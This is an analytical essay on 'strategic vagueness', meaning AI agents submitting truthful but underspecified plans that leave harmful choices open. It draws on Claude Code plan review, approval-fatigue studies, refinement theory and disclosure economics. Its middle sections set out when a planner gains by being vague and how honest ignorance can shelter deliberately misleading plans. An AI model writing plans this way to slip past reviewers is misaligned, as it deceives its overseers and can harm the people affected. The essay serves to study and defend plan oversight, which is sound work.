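# Strategic vagueness in the plans AI systems submit for approval

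## What is a plan review, and what happens after it?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can edit files, run programs or send messages as well as write text. Many agents draft a plan before they act. In a plan review, a person or a second model reads this plan and decides whether the work may start. The review comes early enough to prevent a mistake, and changing a line in a plan takes far less effort than undoing the work.

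The reviewer sees only the written plan, which always leaves out some details of the work. A plan can be entirely true and still leave the most important choice open. Whoever carries out the plan then makes that choice, usually with fewer people watching. Strategic vagueness means writing a truthful but underspecified plan to keep such a choice open.

The planner is the AI system that writes the plan. The plan description is the text it submits, not what happens later. The reviewer is the person or model that approves or rejects that text, and the executor is the system that then does the work. The planner and executor are often the same model.

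### One plan, from request to execution

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode for this purpose. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model in this mode reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan. It cannot edit the source code until the user approves, except in some sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes much the same arrangement for xAI's own agent. It recommends plan mode for ambiguous architecture, unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, which are also the jobs where the most remains undecided.

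Anthropic's course page *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* includes a sample plan for a small job, a self-service page that shows people the status of their claims. The engineer gives the model a statement of intent and a specification, and asks for a plan that names the files to change, the order of work and the tests that will prove it works. The sample plan fits on one screen and lists three files and three steps: add a status endpoint (an address from which the page fetches its data) behind the existing login check, build the panel that displays the data, and link the panel from the portal's menu. The one risk it names is that the claims system accepts only 50 requests per second, so the panel "must cache", or keep copies of recent answers. As proof, it calls for a test file that covers four claim states and a screenshot that matches the approved design.

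The engineer is supposed to question this plan before accepting it, asking what the change could break and which options the model decided against. A prompt then lets the engineer approve the plan and have the agent continue in auto mode, approve it but review each edit, or send the model back to keep planning. A keyboard shortcut also opens the plan in a text editor, where the engineer can rewrite it.

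If the engineer picks auto mode, Claude Code applies any rules the engineer has set for particular commands and allows file reads and edits inside the project folder, except in a few protected locations. Most other actions go to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to block them. Anthropic's list of actions blocked by default includes production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage, sending sensitive data to outside addresses, and several dozen other kinds. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the engineer.

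The line about caching doesn't specify how long the panel keeps a copy or whether each person gets a separate one. If the panel keeps a copy for a day, people see yesterday's status. A careless shared copy could show one customer another customer's claim. The plan permits both. The edits that determine how caching works would normally fall inside the project folder, so they skip the classifier, and the engineer has already chosen not to review them one by one. The tests cover claim states and the screenshot covers layout. Anthropic's course adds a later review that compares the finished changes with the approved plan. This is a safeguard, but any cache at all matches a plan that asks for a cache.

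The gap in the sample plan is an ordinary omission, not an attempt to hide anything. The course advises engineers to revise a plan until a colleague who never saw the conversation could implement the change from the plan alone. The sample probably meets that standard, yet two colleagues could build different caches from it.

### Plans judged by their descriptions

In deployment, a reviewer decides about one job, and the reviewer need not be a person. Claude Code can hand part of a task to a subagent, another copy of the model with its own instructions. Before the subagent starts, Anthropic's classifier reads the description of the delegated task and can block it. The classifier also checks the subagent's actions while it works, under the same rules as in the main session, and reviews its final report.

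Developers also score plans to train or select the models that write them. A grader, meaning a person or model whose score shapes the system, then takes the reviewer's place. Research plans suit this approach because there is no quick way to find out whether one would have worked. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), a language model grades each research plan against a rubric, a list of criteria written for the plan's research goal. The grade becomes the reward in reinforcement learning, a training method that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The grader is the initial version of the model being trained, not a stronger model.

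*PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same difficulty, that a research plan "admits no verifiable answer". Its training tasks come from published papers, with the question taken from a paper's goal and background and the grading criteria from its method and experiments. Earlier pipelines drew both from the same content, so a model could earn the reward by paraphrasing the question. By the team's measure, leakage of the criteria fell to 3.7%, from between 11.9% and 34.1% in existing datasets. In both projects, though, the rubric reward is given for the text of the plan, whether or not anyone carries it out.

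A more ambitious proposal is to replace the actual grader with an idealized one. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes an agent that picks the action *a* with the highest V(*a*), the extent to which the human operator would consider *a* a good action "upon reflection". The usual alternative is an agent that maximizes a formal measure of a goal. Defining V exactly requires defining "the operator" and "upon reflection". Some proposals instead have a language model estimate what a well-informed person would approve after long thought, and use that estimate as the training signal. A familiar objection is that language models learn to predict text, so the estimate may reflect what people commonly write about good conduct rather than what this person would conclude.

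The idea of an ideal judge has a further difficulty when applied to plans, because reflection improves the judge without adding detail to the plan's description. Someone who thinks about "the panel must cache" for a year still does not know which cache the executor will build. An ideal judge might refuse to approve the plan until somebody supplied the detail, but that helps only if the model predicts the refusal when it estimates how the judge would respond. There is a separate dispute about whether it is wise to optimize an agent against any evaluation of this kind.

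### Why execution gets less attention

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents and 3% of its permission prompts, which are requests to approve a single command or edit during the work. Part of the gap exists because most commands are harmless and a plan offers more to disagree with, regardless of how much attention users pay.

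The same article reports an experiment that is harder to dismiss. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. People blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term approval fatigue for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The testers were working in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for its classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Low stakes might explain a low refusal rate overall, but they do not so easily explain why the rate fell as testers saw more prompts. The vendor did not plant anything dangerous in plans, so the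 share of bad plans that the same people would have caught is unknown.

Fatigue comes partly from volume. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents generate intermediate steps faster than a person can meaningfully review them. At each request for approval, the overseer has to remember the goal, the current state of the work and what the agent has already done. Some steps, such as deleting a file, making a payment or publishing private data, are hard or impossible to undo. If someone notices an error in the plan before the agent acts, they can fix it with an edit, but noticing it after an irreversible step may help very little.

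The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues draws mostly on other people's studies. They also propose a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly and developers treat those approvals as evidence of success, so that training could favour "oversimplified plans that are easy to skim". They do not measure whether this happens.

How people divide their attention in practice is the subject of Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, who interviewed 17 experienced developers. They found four forms of oversight work:

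- a priori control, such as setting permissions and standing instructions before handing over a task;
- co-planning, in which developer and agent draft and revise a plan together;
- real-time monitoring of the agent while it works;
- post hoc review of what it produced.

The developers put considerable effort into planning and talked most about reviewing the output, but they rarely monitored the work in between. Several treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, and checked it instead of much of the code. "I don't care what it does in between," one of them said. Others relied on passing tests instead of reading the code. The interviews cannot show how closely agents actually follow their plans.

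The sample is narrow, with 12 of the 17 participants from the same company as the researchers, and the interviews date from July and August 2025. The tasks were also small. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is why so few people monitored, since a quick run on a simple task leaves little to watch. Longer tasks could make monitoring more or less common, because they give people more reason to watch but also make watching harder.

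*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10 of 12 daily agent users said they often watch the agent run to catch errors and wrong assumptions. This sometimes works, and one user stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But participants mostly couldn't follow the running record of the agent's reasoning and actions ("I don't know what it's doing"), and 11 of the 12 also reported switching to other work while they waited. So people may watch execution more than the developers interviewed in the earlier study did, and still not oversee it.

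An agent's work is hard to follow because of its detail as well as its speed. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said that a problem has thousands of solutions, and that an agent left alone will settle an important technical question one way, then forget and settle it differently hours later. A reviewer who approves a high-level plan has not approved any of these decisions individually. Pu and colleagues gave 16 people a side panel that listed the agent's implicit decisions during a run. The panel helped participants notice things they had never specified and would otherwise have discovered only in the finished product.

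### When execution is the better-watched half

A plan review can be a formality. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which a lead agent assigns work to teammates. A teammate can start in plan mode and send its finished plan to the lead for approval, but the software approves the plan as soon as the request arrives, and the lead never reviews it. Any protection comes during execution, when the teammate's edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks.

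Coding work is in some ways easier to check than other work because it leaves a record. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, note that a narrow coding agent with tests and a list of its changes may be easier to verify than a stronger general model that operates an account through the screen. Some developers use this record, including one interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues who reads and approves every line in serious projects. A planner gains very little from giving such a reviewer a vague plan, because the reviewer will see how the executor made the choice the plan left open and can examine it then.

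Most later checks are more selective. A classifier that looks for dangerous kinds of action will stop a mass deletion but is unlikely to stop a badly designed cache. A test suite catches only what its writers thought to test. The risk lies in choices that the plan leaves open and no later check covers. How can a reviewer detect, before approving a plan, that its description leaves a harmful choice open? And would optimizing planners for approval produce such descriptions even if nobody intended them?

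## How can a truthful plan leave a harmful choice open?

The sample plan's line that the status panel "must cache" fits both a careful cache and a careless one. A refinement is one fully specified way of carrying out a plan. For a plan description D, let R(D) be the set of refinements it permits. A one-line plan usually permits a huge number of refinements. Adding a condition to D can remove some of them but can't add any.

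D is truthful if whatever the executor later does lies in R(D). "Do whatever the task requires" meets this condition almost regardless of what the executor does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry notes that specific claims are less likely to be true than general ones, so speakers trade detail against truth. A planner can therefore improve its record for honesty by giving less detail.

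R(D) contains only the refinements that fit both the words of the plan and the rules that actually bind the executor. Nobody would read a plan about caching as permission to delete the payroll system, because other rules forbid that. But if a reviewer assumes there is a rule against deleting customer records and nobody has given the executor one, R(D) is larger than the reviewer thinks.

Now suppose each refinement r causes some amount of harm, h(r), on a common scale. The latitude of D is the spread of harm across what it permits:

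latitude = largest h(r) in R(D) − smallest h(r) in R(D)

A plan can leave a thousand details open and still have almost no latitude, if those details are things like file names. A fully specified plan to delete every customer record is terrible, but it has zero latitude, so the reviewer can see what it would do and reject it.

The reviewer has to guess how the executor will fill in the gaps. Let p(r) be the probability the reviewer gives to each refinement, and q(r) the probability that the executor really chooses it. Then:

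reviewer's error = Σ q(r)·h(r) − Σ p(r)·h(r)

The error is positive when execution does more harm than the reviewer expected. It can be zero even when latitude is high, such as when the reviewer knows the executor's habits well.

### An illustration: cutting storage costs

Take the plan "cut storage costs by removing data no longer needed", with three refinements. The numbers are invented.

| What the executor removes | Harm | Reviewer imagines | Executor chooses |
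|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary build files | 0 | 90% | 20% |
| Old backups | 5 | 9% | 30% |
| Records customers are entitled to | 100 | 1% | 50% |
| Expected harm | | 1.45 | 51.5 |

The reviewer pictures someone deleting temporary files. But the executor has a savings target, and deleting temporary files may not free enough space to meet it. The reviewer's error is 51.5 − 1.45 = 50.05, of which the customer records account for 49. This can happen even if the executor has no wish to hurt customers.

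The reviewer's guess put 70 percentage points too much probability on build files; 21 of those points belonged on backups and 49 on customer records. The error can't exceed this misplaced share times the latitude, so here it is at most 0.7 × 100 = 70. A reviewer can lower this limit by getting a narrower description or by learning more about the executor. For example, knowing about the savings target would have helped even if the text had stayed the same.

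Some extra clauses help far more than others. In the next table, we assume that after a clause rules out some refinements, the reviewer and executor each keep their original proportions among the rest.

| Clause added to the plan | What the executor may still remove | Latitude | Reviewer's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All three | 100 | 50.05 |
| "in a logged job on Sunday night" | All three | 100 | 50.05 |
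| "that nobody has opened for two years" | Backups, customer records | 95 | 49.9 |
| "but no customer records" | Build files, backups | 5 | 2.5 |
| "namely temporary build files only" | Build files | 0 | 0 |

The Sunday-night clause makes the plan longer and more detailed without removing any of the three options. The two-year clause is worse than it looks because it excludes the harmless option, build files, which tend to be recent, while the records that customers are entitled to may be the ones nobody opens. The last clause removes the gap completely, but the job may then miss its savings target. "But no customer records" removes most of the gap and leaves the executor some choice. Even if the executor chose backups every time, the error would stay below 5.

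### Vague words are a small part of it

People call a plan vague for several reasons, but philosophers use the word more narrowly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a term is vague if it has borderline cases. A man 1.8 meters tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and no measurement will settle whether he is tall. "No longer needed" is vague in this sense, because a backup last used eleven months ago could be a borderline case.

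A word can also leave open which qualities matter and how to weigh them, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates with "intelligent". Whether a file is "needed" could depend on how often people open it, how much it would cost to recreate, or whether a customer has a right to it.

Borderline cases make the boundary of R(D) unclear. In 1902, Charles Peirce defined a statement as vague when, for some possible situations, it is intrinsically uncertain whether the speaker would have counted them as excluded or allowed. An executor that picks a borderline refinement has neither clearly followed the plan nor clearly broken it. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, believe that vague words have sharp boundaries but that people can't know where they are. Even if they are right, a reviewer still can't tell whether the plan allows a borderline refinement.

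Still, borderline cases account for little of the freedom that the storage plan allows. Replacing the vague phrase with the two-year clause, a test that a computer can apply, barely changes the reviewer's error.

Most of the latitude in a plan comes from general words, which cover several kinds of thing. "Data", for example, covers build files, backups and customer records. A general word need not have borderline cases, since "prime number" covers infinitely many numbers and has none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "vague" can also loosely mean abnormally general, and this is usually the relevant sense in strategic vagueness.

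A description can be open even without a general word. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that "two or four or six" leaves a number open although its meaning is precise. A plan to remove "build files, old backups or customer records, as required" would have the full latitude of 100. But a reviewer would probably stop at "customer records" because the plan names them. The word "data" permits the same three things without bringing customer records to mind.

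The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an African girl who believes that no elephant can be domesticated, but becomes less sure when she learns that India has another species of elephant and that the word covers more than she had realized. A reviewer could test a plan in the same way, by asking whether learning that "data" includes customer records would make them less confident in it. If it would, the general word mattered to the approval.

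Ambiguity is easier to deal with than vagueness. "Removing" files might mean deleting them or moving them to cheaper storage, and deleting is far more harmful because the company can bring moved files back. A planner can resolve the ambiguity by stating which meaning it intended, but it can't settle a borderline case without giving the word a new meaning. The two encyclopedias classify these cases differently, since the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the possible meanings are close together. For plans, the distance between the meanings matters more than the label. The choice between "delete" and "move" affects the result far more than the choice between "older than 24 months" and "older than 25 months" usually does.

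Omission is the hardest kind of vagueness to notice because it gives the reader no suspicious word to ask about. The storage plan, for example, leaves out whether the executor will make a copy first or warn anyone.

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, discuss omissions in the goals people give to planning systems. They define a side effect as any real-world change that executing a plan causes and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. In one of their examples, a robot truck has to reach a factory, and on the way it leaks oil that blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The goal mentions only the factory, so a plan that traps the animals fully satisfies it. They discuss goals written by people rather than descriptions a planner submits for approval, but an omission enlarges R(D) in the same way in both.

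### Who makes the choice?

Researchers in automated planning have a formal theory of plans that leave details open. Wolfe, in *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning*, observes that earning a PhD may take millions of actions as small as reading a word or pressing a key. No planner can settle all of these in advance, so planners have to reason about high-level actions, such as giving a conference talk, and work out the details later. This is called hierarchical planning. It is hard to know whether a high-level plan will work before its details are filled in.

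Marthi, Russell and Wolfe proposed an answer called angelic semantics. Srivastava, Russell and Pinto build on it in *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, where they contrast two kinds of nondeterminism. In demonic nondeterminism, the environment chooses among the possible outcomes, so the agent must prepare for all of them. In angelic nondeterminism, the agent chooses, so the plan works as long as at least one outcome achieves the goal.

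Their example is a robot that puts down a block from either the left or the right, after which its gripper stays on that side. If the description leaves out the direction, then on the demonic reading no plan can guarantee that the gripper ends up on the left. This is wrong, because the robot can choose to approach from the left.

Working out exactly which states a high-level action can reach often takes too much computation, so planners use two approximations. An optimistic description includes every state that some refinement can reach, and perhaps a few that none can. A pessimistic description includes only states that some refinement can definitely reach, and may leave out other reachable states. If the optimistic description doesn't include the goal, no refinement can reach it, and the planner can drop the plan. If the pessimistic description includes the goal, some refinement will succeed,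 so the planner can commit to the plan before choosing which refinement to use.

A reviewer may wrongly take "pessimistic" here to refer to the worst thing the executor might do. The version of the theory with costs makes the meaning clearer. In *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning*, Vega-Brown and Roy (2018) define an abstract action as a set of concrete plans, such as every path that stays inside one region and ends in the next. A refinement is a smaller set inside it. They value an abstract action by its lowest-cost concrete plan and calculate lower and upper bounds on that cost. The upper bound allows for the worst starting point in a region but still assumes that the robot takes the lowest-cost path from there.

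It follows that an abstract plan judged by its best option never looks worse when options are added, because the original best option is still available. A reviewer worried about the most harmful option should reason the other way, because extra options can raise the maximum harm but never lower it. The storage plan's harm is 0 if judged by its least harmful refinement and 100 if judged by its most harmful. The executor's actual expected harm was 51.5.

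The angelic reading makes sense for a robot planning its own route, because the robot that chooses the path also benefits from a short one. In plan review, the chooser and the beneficiary are different parties. An executor under pressure to save money will choose whatever best meets the savings target, which may be the worst choice for customers. The theory still guarantees that some refinement will achieve the goal, but the reviewer needs to know which refinement the executor will prefer and what other effects that refinement will have.

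More recent work on abstraction leaves the same gap. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) uses a logical language for actions and their effects to define when a high-level account matches the detailed one beneath it. In what it calls a complete abstraction, whenever an action seems possible at the high level, at least one low-level refinement of it must be possible. This is useful for planning, but a reviewer who knows that one acceptable refinement exists still doesn't know whether the others are acceptable.

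A worst-case reading, in which the reviewer judges a description by its most harmful refinement, needs some limit on which refinements to take seriously, because every short description of a physical task permits some disaster. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a robot emptying a dishwasher, with a description that leaves out the exact path and speed of its arm. If the planner has to allow for every possible path and speed, it must consider broken dishes scattered across the kitchen each time the arm moves.

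### A secure specification and a program that leaks

Software engineers often begin with a loose specification and make it more definite in small steps, called refinements, until it becomes a program. In the traditional theory, a refinement is correct if it preserves every property of the specification that the logic can express. Where the specification permits a choice, the programmer may pick any option.

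In *The Shadow Knows*, Morgan describes a program with a visible variable v and a hidden variable h. The specification is "choose v from T", where T is the set of possible values. This reveals nothing about h. But since h is also in T, the programmer may refine the specification to "set v to h", which lets anyone who knows the program learn h by reading v. Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox, and Morgan traces it to a 1988 paper by Jeremy Jacob.

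Suppose T is the digits 0 to 9 and the secret is 7. The program outputs 7, which the specification allows whether the 7 comes from the secret or from chance. No single output breaks the specification. The leak comes from the rule connecting the output to the secret, and traditional refinement doesn't preserve the observer's ignorance of the secret.

Morgan tracks that ignorance by adding a third variable, the "shadow", which contains every value h could still have, given what the observer has seen. A refinement may not shrink this set. "Choose v from T" leaves all ten digits in the shadow, while "set v to h" cuts it to one, so the second is no longer a valid refinement of the first. In a later version of the paper, Morgan states the general principle that the step from specification to implementation should never give an adversary more access to concealed information.

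A second example in Morgan is closer to an ordinary plan. Someone has paid for three cryptographers' dinner, and they want to know whether it was one of them without learning which one. Each pair flips a coin that the third can't see. Each person combines the two coins they can see with a 1 if they paid or a 0 if they didn't, and announces the result. If they combine the values by exclusive-or, where two 1s make 0, each announcement is 0 or 1 and doesn't reveal who paid. Combining the three announcements cancels the coins and shows whether one of the cryptographers paid.

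The cryptographers could instead use ordinary arithmetic, each adding one coin and subtracting the other. The coins still cancel and the final answer is still correct. But if a cryptographer who paid adds a coin showing 1 and subtracts a coin showing 0, they announce 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, which only someone who paid could announce. Both methods fit a description such as "combine the coins so that they cancel", but the second can expose the payer.

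Morgan's proofs apply to small formal programs, and English plans lack the exact meaning those programs have. The comparison still helps to decide what a refinement should include. For example, a plan might be to "test the new checkout page on 50 customers". The executor could pick customers at random, or pick 50 whose past orders all went smoothly. A reviewer who later looks at the list of names may find nothing wrong, since a random draw could have produced the same list. The problem is how the executor chose the customers, so a refinement has to include the rule the executor follows as well as the result.

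The plan also has to include the intermediate steps. In Morgan's model, copying a hidden value h into a visible variable v and then resetting v to 0 still counts as a leak, because the observer has already seen the value. Likewise, an executor might expose customer records by copying them to a public folder, then delete the folder an hour later and leave the disk exactly as the plan described.

### Good reasons to leave a plan open

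Often the planner doesn't yet have the information it needs. It can't know which backups still work until the executor tries to restore them, so naming them in advance would be a guess. Even when the planner has the information, settling every detail may take more effort than it is worth, as in Wolfe's PhD example. Vague language can also be the most accurate choice. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that it lets uncertain speakers stay truthful, and that "around 70" conveys roughly how likely different numbers are, so "this should free around 70 gigabytes" may be a better report than "this will free 70 gigabytes".

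Leaving a choice open is also less risky when someone can undo the result. Vega-Brown and Roy describe an earlier planning system that made its low-level decisions arbitrarily and relied on being able to reverse them. That approach would be reasonable for a storage plan that only moves files, but reckless for one that deletes them.

A planner with a good reason for leaving something open can usually specify what is undecided. Srivastava and colleagues do this formally for a robot that puts objects on a table. Working out which objects will block the robot's next reach takes a lot of computation, so their description lists the effects that are certain and marks the blocking as undetermined. Other software can then calculate it. The equivalent in the storage plan would be "which backups to delete is undecided until the restore test".

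Many gaps are mistakes. Klassen and colleagues list six situations in which people give a planning system an incomplete goal. The person may not realize that a side effect is possible, may misunderstand what the system's terms refer to, or may not know that the system has a term for the thing they care about. The system may have no such term, or may wrongly model the side effect as impossible. Or the person may expect the system to fill in the gaps with common sense, as another human would. A language model writing a plan could make several of these mistakes too. A reviewer makes the last one by approving "data no longer needed" without imagining that it could include customer records.

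### When openness becomes strategic

A vague plan is therefore strategic only if it meets three conditions besides leaving a choice open. First, naming the likely refinement would have led the reviewer to reject the plan or have it changed. Second, the planner knew which refinement was likely or could easily have found out. Third, the planner left the choice open to keep an option that a clearer plan would have put at risk.

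The last condition, purpose, is harder to establish than the other two. One test is to compare what the planner writes with and without approval at stake. Suppose it writes "delete customer records from before 2019" when nobody can reject the plan, and "remove data no longer needed" when somebody can. Neither saving effort nor missing information explains the difference. This comparison requires no theory of what the planner experiences, but it isn't conclusive. In selection-driven vagueness, the planner writes vaguely because vaguer drafts scored better, without aiming at anything. If a model learned this habit only for texts that go to a reviewer, it would show the same pattern.

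The sentence in the storage plan could come from a planner that hasn't looked at the disks yet, or from one that already has a list of customer folders to delete. If the executor behaves as in the example, the reviewer's error is 50.05 in both cases. Adding "but no customer records" reduces the error equally in both, so a reviewer can ask for that clause without deciding what the planner intended.

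## When does a planner gain by being vague?

Suppose the planner in the storage example has already looked at the disks and knows that the executor will delete customer records to meet a savings target. It expects the reviewer to reject any plan that mentions those records. It could write "temporary build files only", but that would be a lie, and anyone who later compared the deletion log with the plan could prove it. If it writes "data no longer needed" instead, the log will be consistent with the plan.

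Whether a planner gains by being vague depends on what it could get with an honest plan and on what happens after a rejection. In an invented example, deleting customer records is worth 100 to the planner, and an honest plan to delete build files is worth 20. With probability *a*, the reviewer approves a vague plan that lets the planner delete the customer records. If a rejection ends the job, the vague plan is worth 100*a* on average, so it is better only when *a* is above 20%.

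Often a rejection only sends the planner back to planning, so it could submit the vague version first and the honest one if that is rejected. It would then earn 100*a* + 20(1 − *a*), which is more than 20 whenever *a* is above zero. The planner loses nothing by trying this unless the rejection makes the reviewer more suspicious of the next draft.

Why would a sensible reviewer approve a vague plan? Around 1980, economists studied nearly the same question about salesmen and buyers, and they first concluded that a sensible buyer wouldn't be fooled by vagueness.

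### Why vagueness should give the planner away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) make essentially the same argument. In Milgrom's version, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. The salesman may report or conceal each piece but can't misreport any, perhaps because the buyer can check or because the law forbids it. A report is a set of possibilities that must include the truth but can be as vague as the salesman likes. The better the product seems, the more the buyer buys and the more the salesman earns.

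In the earlier storage plan example, the reviewer guesses that there is a 90% chance the executor will delete build files (harm 0), a 9% chance it will delete backups (harm 5) and a 1% chance it will delete customer records (harm 100). Every planner knows what the executor will delete and aims to make the reviewer's estimate of the harm as low as possible.

1. If every planner is vague, the reviewer's estimate is 1.45. A planner whose executor will delete build files can bring this down to 0 by stating it, so it does.
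2. Only backups and customer records are now left behind the vague plans. The reviewer's estimate rises to (0.09 × 5 + 0.01 × 100) / 0.10 = 14.5. A planner with backups to delete can bring this down to 5 by stating it.
3. The only planners still being vague are those with customer records to delete, and the reviewer's estimate is 100.

Economists call this process unravelling. By the end of it, a planner gains no more from submitting a vague plan than from openly admitting the plan's problems, and a reviewer who assumes the worst about a vague plan is correct.

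Milgrom's own proof is shorter. A salesman can always disclose everything, so he will never choose a report that makes the product look worse than it is. A rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so if no product is underrated, none is overrated either. Every report must therefore reveal all that matters to the buyer.

Milgrom also had to rule out an outcome in which the buyer ignores all reports and the salesman therefore makes only empty ones. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, but Milgrom set this outcome aside because a buyer who received precise information would surely use it. Plan reviews don't always use the information they receive. For example, the Claude Code feature that approves a teammate's plan as soon as it arrives gives the teammate no reason to write anything informative.

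### Where the argument breaks down

Unravelling started because a harmless planner gained by lowering the reviewer's estimate from 1.45 to 0. Milgrom's buyer chooses how much to buy, so a seller who makes a slightly better impression always sells slightly more. But most plan reviews end in a yes or a no. Suppose the reviewer approves any plan with an expected harm of at most 10. If every planner is vague, the reviewer estimates 1.45 for each plan and approves them all, including the 1% whose executors will delete customer records. The harmless planners have no reason to say more, so unravelling never begins, even though every planner is fully informed and the reviewer makes no mistake.

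A planner may also be vague because precision takes effort. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) studies company managers who choose what to tell investors, and finds that those who must pay to disclose reveal only sufficiently good news. A planner with mildly good news might likewise decide that spelling it out isn't worth the effort, which would make it harder to tell when a planner's silence hides bad news.

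Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of a salesman's data, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favorable pieces. The buyer assumes that whatever was left out is no better than the worst item in the report, so he isn't fooled, but he never learns what it was. A planner whose plan has to fit on one screen can likewise include the most favorable details and leave out the rest.

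The most important gap, which Milgrom points out himself, is that his model assumes the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Without that ability, a buyer can't tell a salesman who is hiding something from one who has nothing more to report. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) takes up this problem for company managers, who often hold back forecasts that would move the share price without changing the company's earnings. One of its two explanations is that investors don't know whether a silent manager has any news. Some silent managers have none, so investors can't treat all silence as the worst possible news.

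### How honest ignorance shelters deliberate vagueness

AI planners are often in the position of Dye's managers, because they write the plan before anyone has done the work. To illustrate the effect, this example uses 10,000 storage plans with the same harms and probabilities as before. The reviewer approves a plan if its expected harm is at most 10. An uninformed planner is always vague because it can't be more precise, while an informed planner is vague only when the harm will be 100.

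If half of the planners are informed, the 5,000 uninformed planners submit vague plans with an average harm of 1.45. Of the 5,000 informed planners, 1% have customer records to hide, and they submit another 50 vague plans, each with a harm of 100. The average harm of a vague plan is therefore (5,000 × 1.45 + 50 × 100) / 5,050, or about 2.4, so the reviewer approves it.

| Planners who are informed | Innocently vague plans | Deliberately vague plans | Expected harm of a vague plan | Reviewer's decision |
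|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 2.4 | Approve |
| 90% | 1,000 | 90 | 9.6 | Approve |
| 91% | 900 | 91 | 10.5 | Reject |
| 99% | 100 | 99 | 50.5 | Reject |

In the top row the reviewer is behaving sensibly. Rejecting every vague plan would stop 50 deliberately harmful ones, but it would also block 5,000 planners who had nothing to hide. (Fifty of those would have done a harm of 100 by accident.)

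The number of deliberately vague plans that get through rises from 50 to 90 as planners become better informed, then drops to zero just above 90%. So improving planners' foresight could make the problem worse for quite a while before making it better. In the bottom row, the reviewer's suspicion also hurts honest planners. The reviewer turns down all 100 uninformed planners, although 99 of their plans would have done a harm of 5 or less.

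The table optimistically assumes that informed planners with harmless plans are precise. If they are vague as well, the expected harm of a vague plan is 1.45 in every row and the reviewer always approves. When 99% of planners are informed, either rejecting or approving vague plans can be self-sustaining. If reviewers reject vague plans, these planners have to be precise to get approval, so vagueness remains a reason for suspicion. If reviewers approve them, these planners have no need to be precise, and vague plans stay harmless enough on average to approve. A reviewer who tried to switch from approving vague plans to rejecting them would reject many good plans during the transition.

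The relevant share of informed planners is the share who would know the particular detail the plan leaves out. A planner that has just listed every folder on the disk can't plausibly claim not to know what "data" covers. Similarly, Dye shows in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that a firm withholds less when investors are more likely to find out whether it has received information. But if ignorance excuses vagueness, a planner with something to hide has a reason not to look at the disk until after approval.

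### Do people see through vague messages?

So far we have assumed that the reviewer reasons correctly about probability. Several laboratory experiments show how real people do. They all use simple games with human players, so none is direct evidence about plans or about reviewers that are language models.

*Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) reports an experiment with a clear conflict of interest. In it, 158 people played 15 rounds as senders or receivers. In each round, the sender saw a number from 0 to 5, all equally likely, and the receiver had to guess it. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. In one version, senders could disclose any range that contained the true number. In the other, they could disclose the exact number or nothing.

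A sender whose number is 2 and who wants a high guess should offer "2 to 5", and senders typically chose ranges of this kind. A receiver who has followed the unravelling argument guesses 2, since anyone with a higher number would have offered a better range. A receiver who takes the message at face value guesses the midpoint, 3.5. Guesses clustered at these two values. On average, the true number lay 13% of the way up the range, while receivers' guesses lay 25% of the way up. Deversi and colleagues classed the 57% of receivers who hardly ever chose the midpoint as sophisticated and the other 43% as naive.

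If 43% of plan reviewers read vague plans naively and approved them, the vague storage plan at the start of this section would earn an average of 43, compared with 20 for the honest one, even if every rejection ended the job. Nobody knows the real percentage for plan reviewers, but either the reviewer's naivety or the planner's possible ignorance is enough to make unravelling fail.

Requiring exact disclosure made naive receivers' mistakes smaller. It also made senders stay silent more often. They disclosed something in 52% of rounds, compared with 75% when ranges were allowed. The overall improvement in accuracy was statistically significant only when Deversi and colleagues excluded senders who had played against their own interest.

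Withholding information also misleads people. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that senders disclosed good information and withheld bad information, and that many receivers were not suspicious enough of what senders withheld. The senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average. Receivers' excessive trust appeared "in the absence of repeated feedback". When Deversi and colleagues showed players the true number after every round, receivers became more sophisticated over time. This is worrying for plan review because a reviewer who approves a bad storage plan may not hear about it until a customer asks for a missing record, if ever.

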